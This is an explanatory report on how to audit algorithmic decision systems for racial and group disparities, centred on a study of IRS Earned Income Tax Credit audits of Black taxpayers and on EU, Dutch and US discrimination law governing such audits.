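The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race or use race to decide which tax returns to audit, but Elzayn and colleagues found that it still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2025, covers about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014. The IRS had selected some 780,000 of these for audit by its ordinary methods. Two of the eight researchers worked for the IRS and the Treasury, and the team had access to anonymised individual returns.

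### The comparison and what it leaves out

The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The weighted estimate of the IRS audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The estimate based on the slope was 1.71% for Black taxpayers and 0.36% for others.

There is little doubt that the disparity exists, but its size is uncertain. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in May 2023 that there was "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate by race. Imputing race from addresses alone widens the bounds on the disparity from 0.81–1.34 percentage points to 0.70–1.74, but even the lower bound is well above zero. Among the North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, the disparity was 0.84 points, or 1.28 when Elzayn and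 colleagues reweighted these voters to resemble taxpayers nationally.

Comparing Black with non-Black taxpayers suited the suspicion behind the study, since an earlier analysis had found that the ten most heavily audited counties were predominantly Black. But the non-Black group combines White, Hispanic, Asian and Native American taxpayers, along with Black people who report Hispanic ethnicity and people of more than one race. If the IRS audits Hispanic taxpayers more often than White ones, the comparison hides that disparity and understates the one between Black and White taxpayers. On a joint return, the study counts only the primary filer's race.

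There is some reason to suspect this. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the records the IRS uses to check who a child's parents are have more gaps for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers. IRS researchers estimate probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories, so a finer comparison is feasible.

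### Tracing the disparity to one tax credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit supports workers on low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children, and about 19% of taxpayers claimed it.

Differences in how often people claim the credit explain only part of the racial disparity in audits. By the weighted estimate, 32% of Black taxpayers claimed the credit, compared with 17% of others, and the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants but only 0.31% of other taxpayers. However, even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as non-Black taxpayers. Among people who did not claim the credit, the disparity was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

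The amount of the overall disparity that comes from unequal treatment of claimants depends on which group's claim rates are used as weights, just as results from the Kitagawa method depend on the choice of reference group. The ranges cover both the weighted estimate and the slope.

| Claim rates used as weights | Unequal audit rates among claimants | Unequal audit rates among non-claimants | Unequal rates of claiming |
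| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group's own | 70–73% | 7–9% | 20–21% |
| Black taxpayers' | 78–83% | 7–8% | 10–14% |
| Other taxpayers' | 32–41% | 10% | 48–57% |

Elzayn and colleagues prefer the top row. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an academic study's estimate of 78% and omits the range. Even the lowest figure is about a third, so the treatment of claimants needs an explanation whichever weights one prefers.

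An automated program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the claimants the IRS audits. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, and staff do not review its selections. It accounts for 78.5% of the disparity among claimants. Staff discretion can therefore explain only a small part of the disparity, though it probably mattered a great deal in the Dutch student-grant case. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 points.

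Black claimants might still owe more unpaid tax. Ordinary audits cannot settle this because of selective labels, but the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, 71,878 of them between 2010 and 2014. Let k be a level of underreporting, meaning the gap between the tax a person should have reported and the tax they did report. Bayes' rule gives the audit rate for group g at that level:

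P(audited | k, g) = P(k | audited, g) · P(audited | g) / P(k | g)

Each audit rate takes its denominator from the random audits and its numerator from ordinary audits. Elzayn and colleagues put claimants with no underreporting in one group and divided the others into ten equal groups by the amount they underreported. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate in every group. Adjusting instead for income, family type and use of a tax preparer reduced the disparity among claimants by only about 28%.

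### Simulating other selection rules

Elzayn and colleagues next asked whom the IRS would audit if it used a different rule. They treated the credit claimants among the randomly audited taxpayers as a complete population whose true tax was known. They then ranked these people by a chosen quantity and selected from the top until they reached the real audit rate of 1.45%.

They tried two targets: the amount of refundable credits a person had wrongly claimed, and total underreporting from any source, including hidden income. For each target, they ranked people once by the true amount, which no agency could know in advance, and once by the prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were largely those available to the IRS. The table uses the weighted estimate of race. The slope gives larger disparities in the same directions.

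| Ranking | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Disparity (points) | Underreporting detected per year | Cost of audits per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 | – | – |
| Overclaimed credits, true | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
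| Total underreporting, true | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 | $8.9 billion | $99 million |
| Total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 | $4.1 billion | $134 million |

Changing the target reverses the disparity because the two groups tend to make different errors. The random audits found a wrongly claimed dependent on 27% of returns from Black claimants and 16% of returns from other claimants. One likely reason is that marriage is less common among Black Americans, and the rules do not let people claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. A wrongly claimed child can cost the government thousands of dollars in credits, but the credits are capped.

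Hidden income has no such limit. Some people who run a business underreport so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. The top 1% of these underreporters included 0.21% of non-Black claimants and 0.05% of Black claimants. Black claimants were more common at moderately high levels of underreporting, but an agency that audits the 1.45% of claimants who owe the most selects almost entirely from the most extreme underreporters.

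A surrogate imitates past decisions, but Elzayn and colleagues fitted the models behind their simulated rules to the findings of random audits, without using the IRS's selection decisions. A simulation can therefore describe a rule that nobody has used, but it needs true outcomes for a random sample. The Dutch agency's random checks would have been far too few for this.

To explain the IRS's real selections, the researchers needed evidence beyond the simulation that the IRS was pursuing overclaimed credits. Government documents describe this as the purpose of the Dependent Database, and the simulated credit rule produced nearly the same disparity as the real selections. A further comparison is more persuasive, because two rules can produce equal disparities while selecting different people. The researchers applied simplified versions of their models to all claimants in 2014 and found that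 the real audit rate rose steeply with predicted credit overclaims but was much less closely related to predicted total underreporting.

### Errors in the prediction model

The choice of target does not account for everything. Ranking by true overclaims gives a disparity of 1.08 points and ranking by predicted overclaims gives 1.75, so prediction errors add to the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues derive a formula for how they do so. Let c be the share of a group that the true ranking selects, ν the share of those people whom the prediction misses, and π the share of everyone else whom the prediction selects instead. With B for Black claimants, N for others and Δ₀ for the disparity under the true ranking, the disparity under the predicted ranking is

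(1 − c_N)(π_B − π_N) + c_N(ν_N − ν_B) + Δ₀(1 − ν_B − π_B)

The three terms are 1.33, 0.13 and 0.28 points, so most of the disparity comes from selecting people whom the true ranking would not have selected. The model selects 2.2% of the Black claimants in this group and 0.9% of the others. People in this group may still have overclaimed, but by too little to rank in the top 1.45%. That may be more common among Black claimants, so the formula does not show that the model is worse at judging their returns.

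Evidence about the IRS's own tools supports the same conclusion. The Dependent Database flags children whom a taxpayer probably has no right to claim. Among taxpayers whose claims random audits found valid, it had wrongly flagged 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. Among those whose claims the audits found invalid, it had missed 76% of Black claimants and 84% of others. Both differences raise the audit rate for Black claimants.

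Missing data are one possible explanation for the disparity. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. The father's Social Security number was missing for 54% of Black claimants and 37% of others, while the mother's was missing about equally often in both groups. A father with a valid claim is harder to confirm if the record does not name him, which fits the large disparity among unmarried men with dependents.

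The researchers also retrained their credit model without six of its twenty most important inputs, those most closely associated with race. The retrained model detected about as much underreporting, with a substantially lower disparity. The researchers could not name the six inputs because IRS policy forbids publishing the characteristics that drive selection, which taxpayers could use to avoid an audit. The Treasury also reviewed the results before publication. Members of the team had seen how the real selection worked, but readers cannot check whether the simulated model resembles it.

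### What a different target would cost

Selecting audits by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit overclaims would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns, because most audits of wrongly claimed children are done by letter. The annual cost would rise by $121 million and detected underreporting by $1.8 billion. With a much higher cost estimate, based on the hours that random audits take, the cost would rise by $295 million, still far less than the increase in detected underreporting. However, detected underreporting is what auditors propose before any appeal, and the IRS does not collect all of it.

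The result also depends on how the agency weighs costs. Subtracting the cost of each audit from the expected gain hardly changes the ranking, but dividing the gain by the cost changes it more, because audits chosen by the credit rule detect about $177 per dollar spent, compared with about $31 under the total-underreporting rule. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has a financial reason to keep auditing credit claims by letter, even though a larger budget would pay for itself.

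### Income, classification and regression

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, had used the same random audits to study income. They compared classification models, which predict whether someone has underreported by more than $200, with regression models, which predict the amount. Each model selected 0.644% of all taxpayers, about 1.1 million people.

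| Model | Revenue per year | Audits that found less than $200 | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classification, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, classification | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, regression | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest classifier was rarely wrong, but it selected nobody from the top fifth of the income distribution and brought in the least revenue. It tended to select people whose tax errors were easy to predict but mostly small. When regression replaced classification, the audit rate rose almost steadily with income and revenue more than tripled.

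Changing the target also worked better than adding fairness constraints to the classifier. Requiring equal true positive rates across income groups, or equal true and false positive rates, cut revenue to between $0.5 billion and $0.7 billion and still left too few audits of people with high incomes. But when Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and selected the returns with the highest predicted yield per dollar, every model concentrated audits on people with low incomes. An audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

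The choice between classification and regression does not explain the racial disparity among credit claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that predicting the probability of an error instead of its size raised the relative audit rate of Black claimants when the target was total underreporting, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits.

The distinction still matters for how the IRS judges its own system. According to GAO, the IRS measured the Dependent Database's performance mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. The classifier achieved a low no-change rate while collecting the least money. The IRS also counts an audit as finding an error if the taxpayer does not reply or sends too little evidence. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75% of mail audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit involved unanswered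 letters, undeliverable mail or insufficient replies.

IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to reply to its letters. When the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may therefore select the kinds of people who do not reply, and treat the lack of a reply as proof that they were the right people to audit.

### Objections to the conclusion

One defence of the IRS is that overclaimed credits deserve priority. Roughly a quarter of spending on the credit is improper, including payments to people who are not entitled to it, and stopping a payment may be easier than recovering it. About two-thirds of audits of claimants take place before the IRS pays the refund. Elzayn and colleagues did not model how much the IRS collects from audits before and after payment, so they have not fully answered this argument. But accepting it would justify at most 55% of the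 disparity among claimants, the 1.08 points that remain with perfect information. Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments but not to pursue them ahead of hidden income.

The random audits may also contain errors. They can miss hidden income, and a parent who cannot document where a child lived may lose a valid claim. If Black families have a harder time obtaining documents, the random audits overstate those families' errors, and even the 1.08 points would be too high.

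The simulations also assume that taxpayers would keep filing as before. If the IRS largely stopped checking claims for children, more people might claim children who do not live with them. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that they left out deterrence, among other aims, and they did not study what happens after selection, such as appeals and collection. They also could not rule out direct discrimination in audits of higher-income taxpayers, where people may help select the returns.

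### What the IRS has done

In his letter of May 2023, Werfel wrote that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September, the IRS (2023) told Congress that its internal work had validated the general findings and that it had made initial changes to how it selected claimants for audit. Werfel also announced that, from October, the agency would substantially reduce the number of audits of refundable credits it conducted by letter. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 he was describing the reduction as dramatic, and that Black taxpayers had made 21% of claims for the credit but received 43% of the audits.

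Cutting the number of audits can narrow the gap in audit rates without making selection fairer. If the IRS had halved its audits of claimants in 2014 without changing how it selected them, the weighted estimate of the overall disparity would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.42 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been audited 2.9 times as often as other claimants.

The IRS has also worked on how it selects returns for audit. TIGTA reports that a new scoring model largely replaced the old one in 2024, and that the IRS obtained many of the missing parental records, although gaps remain for fathers. In a pilot that began in August 2024, the IRS uses machine learning to select claimants with questionable business expenses and audits them by letter. This tests the researchers' proposal in a form that could avoid much of the extra cost. The IRS planned another pilot for the 2025 fiscal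 year, with results about a year later, to test a machine-learning replacement for the Dependent Database's rules.

GAO had found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex and dated from 2001. It made six recommendations, including excluding unanswered audits from the no-change rate and checking the system for bias. The IRS accepted all six, but they were still open in January 2025, and the agency did not expect to finish its guidance on using equity research in audit planning until January 2026. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had done a preliminary analysis of racial disparities under the new scoring model but would not report it until most of the audits had closed. The IRS also had not set a measurable goal for reducing the disparity, though it agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

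## What a finding proves in law and what the report must contain

A measured disparity can start a discrimination case, but a court also has to decide whether the organisation can justify it. European and American law both allow a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the organisation can justify the rule. Since 2025, however, the US federal government has been trying to stop enforcing this restriction.

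### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) compares the legal test for indirect discrimination with the statistics that auditors use. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote the study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and interviewed 14 data professionals at Dutch public and semi-public organisations.

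The test begins with a seemingly neutral rule or practice, such as a points system or the way staff pick files from a list. According to Weerts, leaving protected attributes out of a model's inputs is broadly accepted as enough to avoid direct discrimination, although some researchers have recently argued that using certain proxies can also be direct discrimination.

The rule must put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the law interprets "disadvantage" broadly. A fraud check is a disadvantage even if it ends without a penalty, because it raises the chance of one. A higher risk score can also count, even for people who stay below the threshold for a check. This is another reason to measure disparities in scores separately.

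The auditor has to compare people in a comparable situation. For fraud checks on small businesses in one sector, this means comparing the ethnic make-up of those checked with that of the sector, not of the whole country. Sometimes the auditor doesn't know whom an organisation turned down. Weerts invents a journalist who knows which students started a degree with limited places, but not who applied. Men are 60% of the new computer science students but 50% of the school pupils with suitable subjects. This points to a possible disparity, but the cause could also be that fewer women applied.

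The disputed criterion should not also determine who is comparable, because then no neutral rule could be found to disadvantage anyone. The benefit agency, for example, might try to defeat a claim at the outset by arguing that people with irregular incomes are not comparable to people with regular ones. Income belongs in the justification, where the agency has to defend it as a reason for a check.

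### Justifying the disparity

A justification requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Detecting fraud or working more efficiently is usually a legitimate aim, provided that the organisation documents that aim.

Whether the means are appropriate can be tested with data. Suppose that 30% of the benefit agency's ordinary checks uncover fraud, and that it also checks 500 claimants at random and finds fraud in 50 cases, or 10%. The selection process as a whole then finds fraud three times as often as random selection. But Weerts points out that, in principle, each criterion must be appropriate. Suppose the random checks found fraud in 15 of 120 claimants with irregular incomes (12.5%) and 35 of 380 with regular ones (9.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 10 percentage points, so the agency has not shown that irregular income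 helps to find fraud.

The model must also predict the right target. A model that mostly predicts honest mistakes is not a suitable means of detecting fraud, however accurate it is. Weerts considers it difficult, if not impossible, to justify a complex model that creates a disparity, because nobody can show that the part responsible is relevant and indispensable. A surrogate is weak support for such a defence, since equally good surrogates can differ in which variables they show to be important.

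The means are necessary only if no reasonable alternative would do less harm. An alternative can be reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. In the American tax study, for example, removing six inputs associated with race from a simulated model reduced the disparity but hardly changed the amount of underreporting detected.

Finally, the court weighs the benefits against the harm. Weerts gives the example of the use of cash as a risk factor for fraud, which some people consider proportionate, while others think the link with fraud is too weak to justify the possible discrimination. Neither a ratio nor statistical significance settles this. The American four-fifths rule has no legal force in the Netherlands, and with thousands of records even a difference of 0.1 percentage points can be statistically significant.

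If the organisation succeeds, the disparity is not discrimination in law. Screening women for breast cancer more often than men is an obvious example.

The burden of proof also affects how a court should read an audit. Under the EU's race equality directive, a claimant must establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination, and the organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate. Cen and Alur compare a legal presumption to the null hypothesis of a statistical test, the assumption that stands until the evidence refutes it. Suppose an audit finds a disparity of 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 10. Neither a claimant who had to prove that a disparity exists nor an organisation that had to prove that it is smaller than 5 points could do so with this result.

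### Disparate impact in the United States

American courts examine disparate impact in three steps. The claimant first shows that a specific practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in the 1971 Duke Power case, and in 1991 Congress added them to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*).

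*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and review their pending cases. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their own regulations, and several have done so.

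Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. The Justice Department argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court has held. It also argues that liability for unintended effects pushes organisations to consider race to equalise results, which may violate the Constitution. Private individuals have been unable to sue under the disparate-impact provisions since 2001, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

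The argument about the wording of Title VI does not apply to employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The objection to disparate impact in employment rests on the Constitution, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 does not bind the courts. National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected its withdrawal from the 1978 guidelines, which set out the four-fifths rule, to take effect in January 2027. The withdrawal would leave Title VII in place. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC has also voted to propose ending its collection of workforce demographics. Auditors would then lose one source of data on who works where.

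In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

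The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rule, and in August it still described this as a proposal. Removing the rule would not end disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*).

An unequal selection rate is useful evidence in an employment or housing lawsuit, but it is less useful where the law prohibits only intentional discrimination. There, an auditor needs evidence that decision-makers treated similar people differently because of their group. Matched test cases can provide it, and so can instructions or messages to staff.

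Many states also have their own disparate-impact laws, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, although the executive order instructs the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides them. New York City's Local Law 144 separately requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. As Cen and Alur describe the law, an independent auditor must also test each tool before its first use, the employer must publish a summary, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published result is very poor, though rejected applicants could then use that result as evidence in a discrimination case.

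### Sensitive data under the amended AI Act

European data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Weerts found in January 2026 that Dutch law had no general exception for discrimination tests. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, had an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them.

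The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now rely on it, as may providers and users of other AI systems. For these organisations the article creates no duty to look for bias. Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
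- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

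Under these conditions, the organisation may not be allowed to use individual data if counts from a statistics office are enough to measure the disparity. The ban on access by other parties could hinder outside auditors. Once the data are deleted, nobody can repeat the analysis, which makes it more important to publish the counts for every group.

Article 4a also applies only to AI. A points rule that people wrote by hand may not count as AI, and selection by staff does not. In a case like that of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, an auditor might still have to rely on the statistics office.

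Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. According to Mondaq, both Parliament and the Council supported these dates during the negotiations: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can use Article 4a to prepare before these duties apply.

### Matching statistics to legal questions

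The table lists the main legal questions and the evidence an auditor can offer on each.

| Legal question | Relevant statistic | Benefit example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a group at a disadvantage? | Selection rates and the interval for their difference | 22% against 8%, a difference of 11.4 to 16.6 points |
| Which practice is responsible? | Rates at each stage | The model flags 40% against 20%, and caseworkers select 55% against 40% of those flagged |
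| Does the process treat similar people differently? | Unexplained part, matched test cases | 8 or 6 of the 14 points, depending on the reference group |
| Does the criterion serve the aim? | Results of random checks, with and without the criterion | Fraud in 12.5% against 9.2% of random checks |
| Is there a less harmful alternative? | Disparity and fraud detected under each rule | Unknown until the agency simulates other rules |
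| Who is in a comparable situation? | None | – |
| Is the aim legitimate? | None | – |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harm? | None | – |
| Did anyone intend to discriminate? | None on its own | – |

Statistics can still inform the judgements in the last four rows, and how they are presented can influence the outcome. One of Weerts's interviewees pointed out that a report can describe rates of 25% and 30% as a difference of 5 percentage points or a relative difference of 20%. Several interviewees said that developers should not decide whether a disparity is proportionate, but that organisations sometimes leave the decision to them.

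### Whether to continue profiling

Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of methods for making models fairer, most of which maximise accuracy subject to a limit on some disparity. None of Weerts's 14 interviewees reported using these methods. Weerts argues that they will often fail to prevent discrimination because they ignore the cause of the disparity. For example, a developer can equalise two groups' error rates by making more errors about the better-treated group, which leaves the other group no better off. She recommends finding the cause first and then collecting better data, choosing a more valid target or dropping a criterion.

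Several interviewees wanted clearer guidance on how to carry out a test. The Dutch Technical Agreement for profiling algorithms is meant to provide it. Nearly thirty organisations, including government bodies, universities and campaign groups, wrote the guideline together, and Weerts took part. It is not binding, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her.

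A Dutch state commission advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone, as Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports. The commission argues that these methods are easier to explain, carry less risk of discrimination and could save the government from paying compensation later. It also found that DUO had not sufficiently investigated alternatives to its algorithm. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to show first that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and to test the profiling for discriminatory effects.

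According to DUO's figures, in 2014 about 44% of its home visits uncovered a violation, compared with 3.6% of its random checks. To find the same 1,240 violations at random, DUO would have needed roughly 34,000 visits instead of 2,810. Random selection would have spread the visits equally across groups, but nearly all of them would have been to students who had followed the rules. But the 44% came from a process that the government later apologised for, and a lawful profile might perform less well. An agency could also accept finding fewer violations.

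In the Cursor interview, Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty International, which doubts that the government can profile people properly and thinks it might be better to stop. But she believes profiling should be possible in some cases if an organisation does it very well. She also questions whether profiling is efficient given the cost of the necessary experts and maintenance, and suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

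An agency can reasonably argue for continuing under conditions, but it still needs random checks to show that its criteria work better than chance. Some of Weerts's interviewees said such checks are hard to defend within their organisations, because inspectors see little point in visiting people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. The education minister has promised an independent review of DUO's new system before it is introduced.

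### Judging an audit report

A reader can test an audit report with nine questions.

1. Which groups does it compare, and why? The auditor should have chosen the split before seeing the results, or tested it on separate data.
2. Who is in the base population? The report should say whether it counts everyone, only applicants or only people whom the process could have selected, and justify that choice.
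3. Is there a full table? It should cover every original category, including people whose group is unknown, and the report should say how the auditor obtained or estimated group membership.
4. Do the main figures have intervals? Without one, a finding of "no significant disparity" means little.
5. Did the auditor check any surrogate separately for each group? The report should also compare the surrogate's disparity with the real one.
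6. Does the decomposition use both reference groups? If the report gives only one unexplained part, the other could even have the opposite sign.
7. Which variables does it hold fixed? The report should show how the disparity changes as variables enter, and defend each one.
8. Which stages does it cover? The report should give counts by group for every stage, since an audit of a model cannot clear the staff who use it.
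9. Who drew the sample? If the organisation under audit chose the records, the test cases or the surrogate, the report should say how.
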